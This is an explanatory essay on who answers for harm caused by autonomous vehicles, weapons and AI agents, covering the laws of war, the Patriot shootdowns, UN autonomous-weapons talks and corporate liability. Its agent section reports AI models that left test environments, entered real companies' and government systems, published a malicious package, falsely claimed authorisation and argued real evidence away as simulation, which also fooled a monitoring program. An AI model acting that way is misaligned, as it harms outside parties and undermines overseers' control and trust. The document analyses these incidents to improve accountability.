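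The result changes again if the weather service had forecast the fog and the operator sent the car out anyway. When one company fills every role, as Waymo does, it is responsible for both that decision and the software. If a taxi firm buys its cars from a separate developer, the firm sent the car into conditions that the developer had chosen to allow. Britain's Act can deal with both decisions because it gives the developer and the licensed operator separate duties. The EU directive mainly covers the product, so a claim about the taxi firm's decision would fall under national law. In California, police send the notice to the manufacturer even if the taxi firm made the mistake.

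## What must a commander be able to foresee before using an autonomous weapon?

Road law can compensate a victim regardless of what anyone foresaw, as Germany's does. The law of armed conflict permits attacks that kill people, including some civilians, so whether a commander acted lawfully depends largely on what they expected when they ordered the attack. The commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon is its operator, and the crew members who watch it are its supervisors.

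Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

All three duties concern a particular place and moment. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, something is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Soldiers who fire at what they can see can check those circumstances just before firing, but a commander who launches a weapon that will search for hours has to predict them.

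ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army briefly uses to carry soldiers. While they are aboard, the bus is a lawful target. If they get off and the bus returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes, the weapon hits a protected object. This can happen even if its sensors work perfectly, because the bus looks the same whoever is aboard.

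The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object whoever is inside it, so the commander has less to predict. The commander would still have other duties, because a tank may be parked beside a school when the weapon detects it, or its crew may be trying to surrender.

### How much foresight the law demands

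Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and the law does not require certainty. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway, although it convicted him on other charges. He had expected Soviet troops to pursue his army, and the judges accepted that his fear was reasonable even though the pursuit never came.

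This standard protects a commander whose weapon does something that nobody could reasonably have expected. It gives much less protection to a commander who had no basis for predicting what the weapon would do, because weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires some estimate of the harm. A commander needs to know what kinds of object the weapon might mistake for a tank, how many of those are likely to be in the area, who may be near them, and what the weapon will do if it loses contact, but does not need to know which tank it will hit. The duty to call off an attack is especially hard to carry out after contact is lost, and Devitt's advance control directives are one attempt to make such decisions beforehand.

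US policy assigns part of this work to people other than the commander. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Testers must establish that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Trained personnel must be able to understand its controls and see from them what the weapon is doing. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

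These are policy duties, so breaching them does not in itself breach international law. The directive doesn't specify how much judgement is "appropriate", and it exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that protect bases and ships from sudden attack by missiles and similar threats. These defensive systems are among the oldest autonomous weapons and their tasks are comparatively predictable, but they can still meet conditions their designers did not expect.

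### The Patriot shootdowns

On March 23, 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent towards its base matched them. In findings the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, its board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

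The crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked the information about other air traffic that might have made them doubt the symbol. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms.

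The Patriot's crew decided to fire, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it. The board found that the rules for firing in self-defence were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had mistaken for a missile.

In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance in the war, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties, which would look excellent in a test report. But if the nine missiles and two aircraft were the only targets they engaged, nearly one in five was friendly. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success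 and recommended giving crews more control, with changes to software, displays and training.

Neither body assigned individual blame in its published findings, and no court convicted anyone over the three deaths. War crimes law was little help because its rules on attacks protect civilians, not an army's own pilots. The inquiries identified many contributors, including the people who wrote the classification criteria, planned the training and sent the battery to war without its communications equipment. Each made the mistake more likely, but none chose to shoot at a friendly aircraft.

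### What the UN expert group agreed

Some governments want rules specifically for autonomous weapons. They have discussed such rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. On September 4, 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a possible agreement, but did not decide whether that agreement would be binding.

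EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained shortly before adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An air-defence missile that can kill a pilot without human intervention would therefore seem to qualify, even if its main purpose is to stop other missiles.

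The chair also distinguished between sending a weapon to attack a particular formation that personnel have identified and giving it a category, such as tanks, from which it chooses what to attack. The formation is a "specific group", which can take the weapon outside the definition, while a weapon given only a category remains within it. The scattered tanks in Just Security's hypothetical would be a hard case because the group that personnel chose no longer exists.

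According to the ICRC, the draft before the group's final session prohibited using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. On the last day, Türkiye listed this paragraph among those still worded as a "must". The draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for testing in realistic and varied environments.

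In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains a small change that affects how much commanders have to know. Because it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, the text would instead require that it can be understood. His later summary of the adopted report uses the same wording for the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A manufacturer could meet that requirement with a good manual, but whether the commander has read it depends on training and on the duty of precaution.

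### How limits make effects easier to anticipate

The adopted report requires human judgement and control, and specifies measures for exercising them. In an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), these measures included limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, and number of engagements. Invented figures can illustrate what each limit does. Suppose a weapon searches for tanks but mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a tank and attacks it. Each hour, it comes across two new lorries in each square kilometre it searches.

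| Search area | Duration | Lorries encountered | Chance of attacking at least one lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km² | 1 hour | 10 | 1% |
| 5 km² | 12 hours | 120 | 11% |
| 50 km² | 12 hours | 1,200 | 70% |

If the weapon encounters *n* lorries and mistakes each one with probability *f*, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The commander can estimate *f* from testing and control *n* by limiting the search's area and duration. These limits are useful because the estimate of *f* may be wrong. If drivers in this region cover their lorries with tarpaulins and the true rate is one in 100, the risk rises to about 10% in the smallest search, but an attack on a lorry becomes practically certain in the largest.

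A cap of one attack prevents a second mistake but does not make the first any less likely. Without a cap, the weapon has a 34% chance of hitting two or more lorries in the largest search. Limiting the types of target can reduce *f*, since a lorry is much less likely to be mistaken for a warship at sea than for a tank.

Networks of weapons make these estimates harder. As EJIL: Talk! points out, one sensor may find a candidate target, another component may confirm it and a third may attack it, and the components filling these roles can change during an operation. It may therefore be impossible to know in advance which combination will make up the weapon. Testers may have checked every component but never that combination, which would leave the commander without a measured value of *f*.

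### What the text left out

The chair removed a paragraph that used the word "shall" because some delegations objected that the word was treaty language. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. The July 2026 draft also no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature. The ICRC asked the group to restore this restriction and to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

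The ICRC made that second request partly because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier who is about to surrender may still be holding a rifle, and the weapon would have to detect that intention. The ICRC also sees a risk that police forces, criminals or armed groups could use these weapons. A ban on targeting people would be easier for a commander to apply than a case-by-case prediction, but it would also rule out use against soldiers where no civilians could be present.

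### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with these elements. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

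The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. It criticised the new mandate as diluted and said the mandate would delay prohibitions on weapons that target people. The ICRC also regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward".

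The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent of a stronger agreement.

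Türkiye attached conditions when it joined the September consensus. It said that the elements create no new legal obligations, that human control need not be constant or direct, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It is also not a party to Additional Protocol I, and said that accepting words such as "must" did not mean accepting them as customary law binding on every state. So two governments can support the same prohibition but disagree about whether it binds them both.

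### Why criminal law may miss the commander

A commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime, just as they would with a rifle. Accidental killings are harder to prosecute because the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, usually requires proof of intent and knowledge. Prosecutors can meet this requirement by showing that the accused knew a result would follow in the ordinary course of events, but in 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeals judges interpreted this as virtual certainty.

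In the invented tank search, even a 70% chance of attacking a lorry falls short of that. Each 5 km², twelve-hour search carries only an 11% risk of a wrongful attack, but a commander who orders it a hundred times can expect the weapon to attack about twelve lorries and is practically certain to cause at least one wrongful attack. Prosecutors normally have to prove knowledge for a particular attack, so it is unclear whether near-certainty about the whole campaign would be enough.

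This difficulty already exists with human crews. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew mistook the hospital for the Taliban-held building they were looking for. In 2016 US Central Command disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It said the strike was not a war crime because unintentional errors and equipment failures had caused it. Military discipline can therefore punish people whom war crimes law does not, although the penalties are usually much lighter.

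Command responsibility can make military commanders guilty even if they did not intend a crime. Under the Rome Statute, it applies when forces under their control commit crimes that the commanders knew or should have known about, and the commanders fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule requires a crime by human subordinates, so it does not cover what an autonomous weapon does on its own, because a weapon cannot commit a crime. It could still apply to a general who ignores reports that junior officers are deliberately launching autonomous weapons at civilians, because those officers are committing crimes.

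### Recklessness, state responsibility or the existing law

One proposal is to convict commanders for recklessness, meaning that they knew of a serious and unjustified risk and took it anyway. The Yugoslavia tribunal set a precedent in its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that the crime of wilfully attacking civilians includes recklessness but not negligence. Under that standard, a commander who knew the figures for the 50 km² search and ordered it for little military gain could be guilty.

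A recklessness standard would still not cover a commander who carelessly assumed that the weapon was safe. The standard also has to be compatible with the rule of proportionality, which allows commanders to accept some risk to civilians. A court would therefore need to decide whether the risk was unjustified, given what the commander knew about the weapon's tests and the area. Good records of both would help courts protect careful commanders and convict reckless ones.

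The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued instead in *War Torts* (2016) that states should answer for serious violations of the law caused by autonomous weapons, even when no individual is criminally guilty. States are already responsible for the acts of their armed forces, and Additional Protocol I provides for compensation when they break its rules. Holding the state liable avoids having to prove what a commander was thinking, and a state that pays for a weapon's mistakes has a reason to test it better. But victims of war often have no court in which they can sue a foreign state. There may also be no violation if the commander took every feasible precaution, and the state would then owe nothing unless new rules made it liable without fault.

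State payment would not satisfy those who, like Sparrow, think somebody must be to blame for each death, but it would at least allow compensation to be paid without first finding a culprit.

Russia and Türkiye hold that existing law is enough. Additional Protocol I partly supports their view, because it already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC describes the new prohibition as putting that rule into practice. A commander who cannot anticipate what a weapon will hit should therefore not launch it, with or without a new treaty.

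The older rule doesn't specify how predictable a weapon must be, how long a search may last, or what testing a commander may rely on. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Specific limits on area and duration would also be easier to enforce before anyone is hurt, because an inspector can check whether an order included them but cannot easily check whether a commander's expectation was reasonable. Existing law is therefore adequate for the clearest cases of unpredictability, but much less so for a weapon that works well in some places and poorly in others.

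### Can testing make these weapons predictable?

Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades, although Holland Michel argues that some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate, which suggests that no amount of testing would be enough. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, tracks fast objects approaching a ship and can fire on them without further orders. Its task is narrow, it stays with the ship it protects, and each engagement lasts seconds. The crew can switch it off when friendly aircraft are near.

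The Phalanx's record includes serious mistakes. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at chaff, radar-reflecting material that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and hit the *Missouri*. Nobody died. In 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. In both cases, as with the Patriot, something friendly had entered an area where the system was set up to find threats.

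Testing can make an autonomous gun reasonably predictable when it protects a ship in an empty stretch of sea, because testers can fire missiles and drones at it repeatedly and the crew can keep most other objects away. But the gun's record is weak evidence of how a weapon that searches a populated region for vehicles will behave. There, the commander controls far less of what the weapon encounters, and tests cover a much smaller share of the situations it could face.

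Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not just whether it is autonomous. For a commander, the setting matters at least as much as the degree of autonomy. The Patriot had a narrow task and human supervisors, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. More tests against missiles would have revealed little about the danger to them, but flying friendly aircraft past the radar on their normal approach routes might have exposed it before the war.

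Some missions also require giving a weapon the freedom that makes it hard to predict. An army may want a weapon to search a wide area for mobile missile launchers because it doesn't know where they are. Restricting the search to a few square kilometres for an hour would make civilian harm easier to estimate, but the weapon would probably miss the launchers. For the wider search, the commander needs much better evidence about the weapon and the area than a ship's captain needs for a Phalanx. If nobody can provide that evidence, the prohibition on effects that "cannot be anticipated and limited" should rule out the launch.

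## Who answers when an AI agent mistakes where it is or what it may do?

A commander can confine a weapon to a few square kilometres and a single hour, but an AI agent can act on any system that its network connection, passwords and tools let it reach, including systems on other continents whose owners have never heard of it. Nobody has a full list of its design conditions, and it may work for hours or days without anyone monitoring it.

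### Permissions in place of physical limits

The closest thing an agent has to a car's operational design domain is its permissions: the accounts it can log in to, the files it can change, the money it can spend and the networks it can reach. These settings determine what the agent *can* do, but what it *may* do depends on authorisation from its operator and the owners of any other systems involved.

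What an agent can do rarely matches what it is authorised to do. Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to renew the office's software licences and gives it access to her mailbox and the company's payment card. The agent can now also read her payslips and buy things the office doesn't need. She hasn't authorised either, but she may not have thought to forbid them, and agents in experiments rarely respected restrictions that their instructions left out. An agent that exceeds its authority may see only another login page, which is a less obvious sign than the change of road when a car leaves the motorway.

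Whoever sets an agent's permissions also changes its operating conditions from those the developer tested. A specialist in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* to an OpenAI incident in July 2026 points out that an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change. A test in which the agent could only read files is weak evidence of how it will behave when it can also delete them.

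Small risks at each action also add up over a long task, and one mistake can lead to many more because the agent bases later actions on it.

### Four tests that reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

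All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could search. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do, so they ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

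| Model | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's systems after its own target shut down | It recognised that the company was real |
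| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's details | It used up its computing budget |

Only the internal research model stopped because it realised its mistake. Mythos 5 published a package that ran on 15 outside systems, and it used information from one of them to enter a security company's database.

### How the models explained the evidence away

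Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Early in the run, it wrote that a registration page seemed real and that, if so, publishing its package there would be a real attack and unacceptable. One step later, it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It took the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

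In its September assessment, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on a real system. It showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The false briefing may explain part of this difference, since the copies saw each result without the original instructions.

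But a false belief cannot explain everything the model did. The researchers replayed the moment before it committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, yet it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as often as before. When told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, it did not publish the package by that route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

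Reminders also lost their effect quickly. An instruction to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. An operator who states a limit once, at the start of a thirty-hour task, should not assume it will be as effective at the end.

The internal research model did investigate where it was. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model reached the internet. It tested whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence it had gathered to be signs of a real system, compared with the 31% it had judged that way in the original run. Its later decision to stop was partly luck, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model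 backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it was allowed to do, whereas Mythos 5 was wrong about where it was. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers interrupted replays to ask, it claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time, but when they asked who had granted it, its answer was always that nobody had. Better information about its surroundings would not have corrected this mistake. Evidence that the company had existed for years reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the site only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share to 23%, mostly visits that only read data, and an explicit prohibition in its instructions cut it to zero.

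The case of the early version of Opus 4.6 is the hardest to blame on the model alone. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run. Between those attempts it entered the outside machine, without ever questioning whether it was authorised to do so.

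### Configuration error or misbehaviour?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which it said had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It still named the configuration error as the immediate cause, but added that the error had exposed misaligned behaviour that its pre-release tests had missed. It described this behaviour as recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

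The September account fits the evidence better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too, so a mistaken belief that it had no internet access cannot be the only cause.

Assigning a percentage to each cause would be pointless. If the connection had been closed, nobody outside would have come to harm, and a model that stopped at the first clear sign of a real system would have done far less damage. Kiener's case of the car that crashed because of both its software and its tyres has the same structure.

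Blaming the model's behaviour also takes no blame away from people. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model on them only for accepting failure. The company doubted the quality of these tasks and suspected that they made the model lazy. Its employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and the company chose that version. Anthropic now calls this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. The model's biased reasoning was therefore probably in part the result of a product decision, made on incomplete evidence by people who could have chosen the other version.

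These findings come from Anthropic, whose own conduct is in question, although it criticised itself more harshly in its September account than in its first. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic also ran newer models through a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary work, but they suggest that better training can reduce the problem without eliminating it.

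### The breach of the Medicare portal

The argument in the Australian case was more about how long the agent's developer took to tell anyone than about what the agent had done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

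OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had documented it by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

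| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 92 days. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days, but it would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to notice the breach. Once Anthropic looked, it was much faster, sending notices to the three affected organisations three days after identifying the July incidents, though it had not yet reached one of them. But the earliest of those incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it reached had detected the intrusion. In both cases, the victims depended on the developer to search its own records.

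Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. In *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Hollingworth (2026) reports that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth adds that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

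The government also ordered a rapid review and on November 10 accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set neither a reporting rule nor a start date. The government plans AI safety legislation in 2027, with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

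### What the law already covers

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend against a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new liability. The injured party must still prove a claim such as negligence, and the defendant may still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were at fault. Suppose the company whose records Opus 4.7 downloaded sued in California. Anthropic could not argue that Claude had acted by itself, but it could argue that Irregular had left the connection open. It would find it harder to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable, because it had described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in documents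 published with earlier models.

A tribunal in British Columbia had already rejected a similar excuse in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Contract law is also unhelpful to a company that regrets its agent's purchases. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

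Criminal law is hard to apply to AI agents. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI says that the Medicare breach was unintentional, and nobody has shown that any of its staff knew of it at the time. Prosecutors can sometimes attribute intent to a company whose culture tolerated the offence, but that is hard to prove. Privacy law also leaves a gap, because Australia's data breach rules rely on the organisation that holds the personal information to report a serious breach, and that organisation may not know that one has occurred. The rules also do not apply if the intruder took no personal information.

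The Australian review therefore proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if an employee or contractor bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI agents would make a company's liability depend mainly on its precautions instead of what its staff knew. But the bribery offence depends on a human who pays the bribe, and an agent, like an autonomous weapon, cannot commit a crime. Legislators would have to define the new offence by what the agent did, such as entering a system without permission, and decide which precautions are adequate when even careful developers cannot find every fault.

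### Dividing the duties

In the Medicare case OpenAI both developed and deployed the agent, so there was little need to divide responsibility. Ordinary office use involves at least a model developer, a company that deploys the agent and an employee who gives it a task, and each knows and controls different things.

| | Knows best | Should do | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves in tests | Test it on impossible tasks and unclear limits; disclose weaknesses; search for incidents and report them | Faults it knew of or could reasonably have found |
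| Deploying company | What the agent can reach | Grant only the access a task needs; state what is off limits; provide a way to stop | The access it granted and the training of its staff |
| Individual user | What the task is for | State the purpose and any special limits; report odd behaviour | Instructions they knew, or should have known, were improper |

Suppose an employee at a letting agency asks an AI agent to delete the files of former tenants. The agency has given the agent full rights on a server that it shares with another firm, and the agent deletes that firm's files as well. The employee's instruction was reasonable, and she did not know that the agent could access the other firm's files. The agency is mainly responsible, because it granted far more access than the task needed. The developer shares the blame if it knew that the model tended to treat everything it could access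 as part of its task and didn't warn customers. The employee would deserve much more of the blame if the agent had reported that it lacked access and she had given it an administrator's password.

Contracts can assign such duties before anything goes wrong. Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the test environment is sealed, confirm that the exercise is solvable, and state which systems are in and out of scope. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction applies whether or not the connection is open, whereas a false claim gives the model no guidance on what to do.

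These arrangements work less well for small customers. A letting agency, for example, cannot inspect a model's training or negotiate terms with its developer, and may have bought the agent from an intermediary that knows little more. A developer that discloses less has a weaker case for blaming the customer.

### Naming one employee as the owner

Many organisations want one named person to answer for each agent. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, advises large organisations to appoint a named executive accountable for the risks of their AI use. The advice rests on the sound principle that humans keep all of the responsibility because machines cannot take a share of it. If nobody in particular has to answer, each department may assume that another one is checking.

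One person need not bear all the responsibility for an agent's mistake. If a company names as responsible a junior employee who cannot see the agent's permissions, change them or stop its work, it has created a moral crumple zone. The employee takes the blame, although managers decided whether to buy the agent, what to connect it to and how many to run.

The Anthropic incidents suggest that such an owner might have little control. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run. At 30 seconds each, a person would need almost 16 hours to check them all, and the owner of five such agents would need about two working weeks. Reading the model's explanations instead could easily mislead a tired employee, as it misled one of Anthropic's own monitoring programs. That program flagged only about 1% of the actions in the run, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With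 the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

In California, an employer usually has to pay for harm an employee causes in the course of work, and must generally cover losses the employee incurs by doing the job. The law therefore protects the employee's savings better than their job or reputation.

An executive who can cut off access, delay a launch or pay for more staff is a much fairer choice of owner, and the Australian advice specifies an executive. The EU's AI Act similarly requires companies that use systems it classes as high-risk to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters most, since training an owner to recognise trouble achieves little if they need other people's approval to switch the agent off.

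An employee without that authority can still be the contact who gathers the records and explains what happened, provided everyone understands that being accountable in this way is not an admission of blame. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to a general inbox and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A named contact on each side would probably have shortened that delay considerably.

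## Which limits and safeguards keep a system within its operator's intent?

Operators and developers can restrain a system while it runs in several ways, though nearly all of them reduce the work it can do. Making someone accountable for the system does not restrain it during operation.

### Bounds on area, time and number of actions

Suppose a drone patrols a nature reserve for wildfires and can drop foam on any it finds. It meets unplanned situations, ones that neither its developer nor its operator prepared for, at an average rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour. A hot-air balloon landing in a clearing might be one. If these situations arise independently, a patrol of *A* square kilometres lasting *T* hours meets an average of 0.01*AT* of them, and the chance of meeting at least one is

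*P* = 1 − e<sup>−0.01*AT*</sup>

| Patrol | Expected unplanned situations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km², 6 hours | 1.2 | 70% |
| 10 km², 6 hours | 0.6 | 45% |
| 10 km², 3 hours | 0.3 | 26% |

Halving both the area and the time cuts the risk of meeting something unplanned from 70% to 26%, but the drone then does only a quarter of the patrol. Three more short flights would complete the patrol but bring the combined risk back to 70%. Shorter flights therefore help only if the operator leaves part of the work undone, or uses the breaks to check the reserve and correct the drone's instructions.

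It is often better to choose which part of the area to leave out. Suppose the rate is 0.04 in the 4 km² of the reserve around a village and 0.0025 in the other 16 km², so the average is still 0.01. A six-hour patrol that avoids those 4 km² keeps 80% of the area and has a 21% chance of meeting anything unplanned, which is lower than the chance after halving both area and time.

The operator can also cap the number of actions a system takes, one of the limits that the UN expert group considered for autonomous weapons. If a firefighting drone is capped at two foam drops a day, it can drop foam on at most two barbecues that it mistakes for wildfires. The cap also prevents it from putting out a third real fire that day.

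Limits also work when the system fails to detect its own mistake. In two of Anthropic's test incidents, only a limit on time or computing stopped the model, though both limits were far too loose.

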